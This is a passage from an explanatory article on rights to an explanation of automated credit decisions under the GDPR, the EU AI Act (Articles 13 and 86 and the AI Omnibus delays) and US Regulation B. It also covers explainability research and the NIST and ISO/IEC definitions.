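In CK's case, the company that produced the score had to explain it, even though it was the phone operator that refused the contract. This follows from an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an automated credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If the lender bought its scores from an agency and nearly always followed them, the applicant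 could ask the agency how it scored her.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. If a software company built the network and the lender uses it, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

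| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must inform or explain | The software company, as provider | The lender, as deployer |
| Who receives the information | The lender | The applicant |
| When | With the system, as instructions for use | After a decision that affects her |
| What it covers | How to interpret the output, and what the system can and cannot do | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

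Under the official text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the applicant can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the lender if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13 does not require the software company to explain anything to her.

The two EU laws overlap, but Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean that the GDPR right, where it applies, replaces the one in Article 86. Article 86 would then matter most when a loan officer reads the network's score, considers other evidence and decides herself. Her decision is not fully automated, so the GDPR right may not cover it, but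 Article 86 would still entitle the applicant to learn what part the score played.

The written rule may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exception, so a lender that used the written rule to refuse people automatically would still have to explain its decisions.

BEUC wants official guidelines to link Article 86 to the right to complain. It thinks explanations should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as the absence of human oversight, and that lenders should provide them without being asked. This would make complaints easier, but it seems to go further than Article 86, which requires only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could explain both accurately without revealing that nobody had tested its network for bias.

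### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR duties already apply, but the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for the first three sections of Chapter III, including Article 13, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review, credit assessment is among the postponed uses, so the software company does not yet owe the lender the information in Article 13.

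Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the general starting date of 2 August 2026 as unchanged. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written for the Austrian social affairs ministry before the Omnibus, gives that date for Article 86. Read literally, the timetable means the lender already has to explain its decisions under Article 86.

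There are two reasons to doubt this. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act's rules for high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless a system's design later changes significantly. (Article 111 treats some systems differently, including those meant for public authorities.) If the lender's network is already in service, the lender might not owe an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028.

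Because of the exemption, Article 86 probably does not bind this lender now, but the Omnibus is not explicit on this point, and a court could read the provisions differently. An applicant who wants an explanation in December 2026 has a much stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

### The reasons an American lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether or not it uses AI. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough, so a notice that said only "You scored 5 and needed 6" would be inadequate even if it faithfully explained the decision.

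The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, but the official commentary on Regulation B gives the lender some choice in selecting them. For example, the lender may select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or it may compare the applicant with those who only just passed.

The choice can change the letter. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 30,000 in income, one missed payment and four years in their job.

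| Factor | Her points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| Missed payments | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in the job | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Missed payments would be the first reason under either method. The second would be her income under one method and her time in the job under the other, and both letters could be lawful. Neither letter would show her how close she had come to approval.

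The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the closest reason on the sample form if that was not the real one. Circulars interpret existing law, so the basic duty comes from the Act and Regulation B and would remain if either circular were withdrawn.

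### Explaining a model someone else built

These laws can require a lender to explain a network it bought. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, studied what people in this position want to know. They interviewed 71 engineers, designers, managers, legal staff, end-users and others who develop or use language models at ten private organisations.

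About half the participants (53%) mentioned wanting information about design decisions, and 47% mentioned the system's rationale for an output. Only 20% mentioned explanations that relate an output to the input and other information the model used, which is closer to what SHAP or LIME provides. Participants generally took transparency to cover more than the model, including its training data and reports about other organisations in the chain.

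Several deployers admitted that they did not know what harm AI systems could cause, so they could not ask for the relevant information. Suppliers may also want to withhold details to protect business secrets and reduce the risk of attack. Staff who assessed model quality, in turn, said they needed to know about customers and end-users to check for social bias, but had no way to find out.

These are early results from people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, and the study did not test whether any deployer could explain a decision. Still, it suggests that a lender may not know what to request from its supplier. Balayn and colleagues conclude that lawmakers cannot define duties to explain solely by asking people what they need. This supports a rule like Article 13, which requires the provider to supply certain information whether or not the deployer thinks to ask.

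A lender can still explain some things without its supplier's help. If it can submit altered applications, it can find out whether another 5,000 of income would have changed the decision, the kind of information the CJEU suggested might be enough. But the supplier must not have changed the network since the refusal, and the lender must know every input. If the network uses the applicant's address to look up data about her neighbourhood, changing her income will not reveal that.

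*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that the supplier help with this by providing cards that present explanations of individual outputs in an accessible form. Providers could supply the cards under Article 13, and deployers could use them to write explanations under Article 86. Until Article 13 applies, the lender would have to secure such help in its contract, even though its own duty under the GDPR already exists.

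### Transparency in law and in research

Researchers usually treat transparency as a property of a model, meaning either access to its workings or an understanding of them. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that the word has a broader meaning in law, where it describes the relations between a system, its developers, its users and society. They call this difference the "transparency gap". In law, transparency is a means of, for example, letting people contest decisions or establishing who is to blame, whereas researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as an end in itself.

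Under the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, a lender that published its whole network would provide access but would not satisfy the GDPR, because the applicant could not use millions of settings to contest the lender's refusal. A short, accurate letter could satisfy the GDPR even if the network remained secret.

Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency in the AI Act. User-empowering transparency helps people interpret a system's output and oversee it. Compliance-oriented transparency consists of documents, logs and tests that show whether the provider has followed the rules. The lender's records could satisfy an auditor without helping the applicant. She might also receive a clear letter from a lender whose records are too poor for anyone to investigate a pattern of unfair refusals.

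They worked mainly from the 2021 proposal for the Act, which had no equivalent of Article 86, so the final law does more for applicants than the version they analysed. Their description of explainable AI is also too sweeping, because researchers such as Krishnan already treat interpretability as a means to another end. But they sensibly warn researchers not to assume that an explanation method meets a legal duty, and lawmakers not to demand more understanding of a black box than any method can provide.

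They also want regulators to assess an explanation tool together with the system it explains. SHAP might work well in general but produce misleading letters when a lender uses it with an unsuitable comparison group. Testing SHAP and the network separately could miss this.

### Definitions in standards

Standards bodies have published definitions that organisations can use in trying to meet such duties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it. It describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in light of its intended purpose. NIST associates transparency with what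 happened, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it did so.

The lender could provide transparency in this sense by telling the applicant that a network had scored her application. Explainability would concern how the network combined her three inputs, and interpretability would concern what a score of 5 meant for her loan and why she received that score. Rudin instead uses "interpretability" to refer to the form of the model.

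The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "explainability" as an umbrella term because the field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines it as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for an AI system's behaviour. The term includes methods that help people interpret a system for themselves, and it covers much of what NIST divides between explainability and interpretability. Like the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it makes explainability depend on the audience.

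The specification's section on stakeholders' objectives has separate entries for users, developers, providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, authorities and "AI subjects", such as the applicant. This list resembles the roles listed by Tomsett and colleagues but separates more of the companies in the supply chain. Another section classifies explanation needs by properties such as the audience's expertise and the completeness and depth of the information, and classifies methods by form and technical approach.

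ISO/IEC intend the specification as practical guidance for complying with regulations, whichever term a regulation uses. A lender could use it to choose a suitable explanation for applicants and to specify what it needs from its software supplier. But the specification creates no legal duty, so following it would not excuse the lender from giving applicants the information the GDPR requires.
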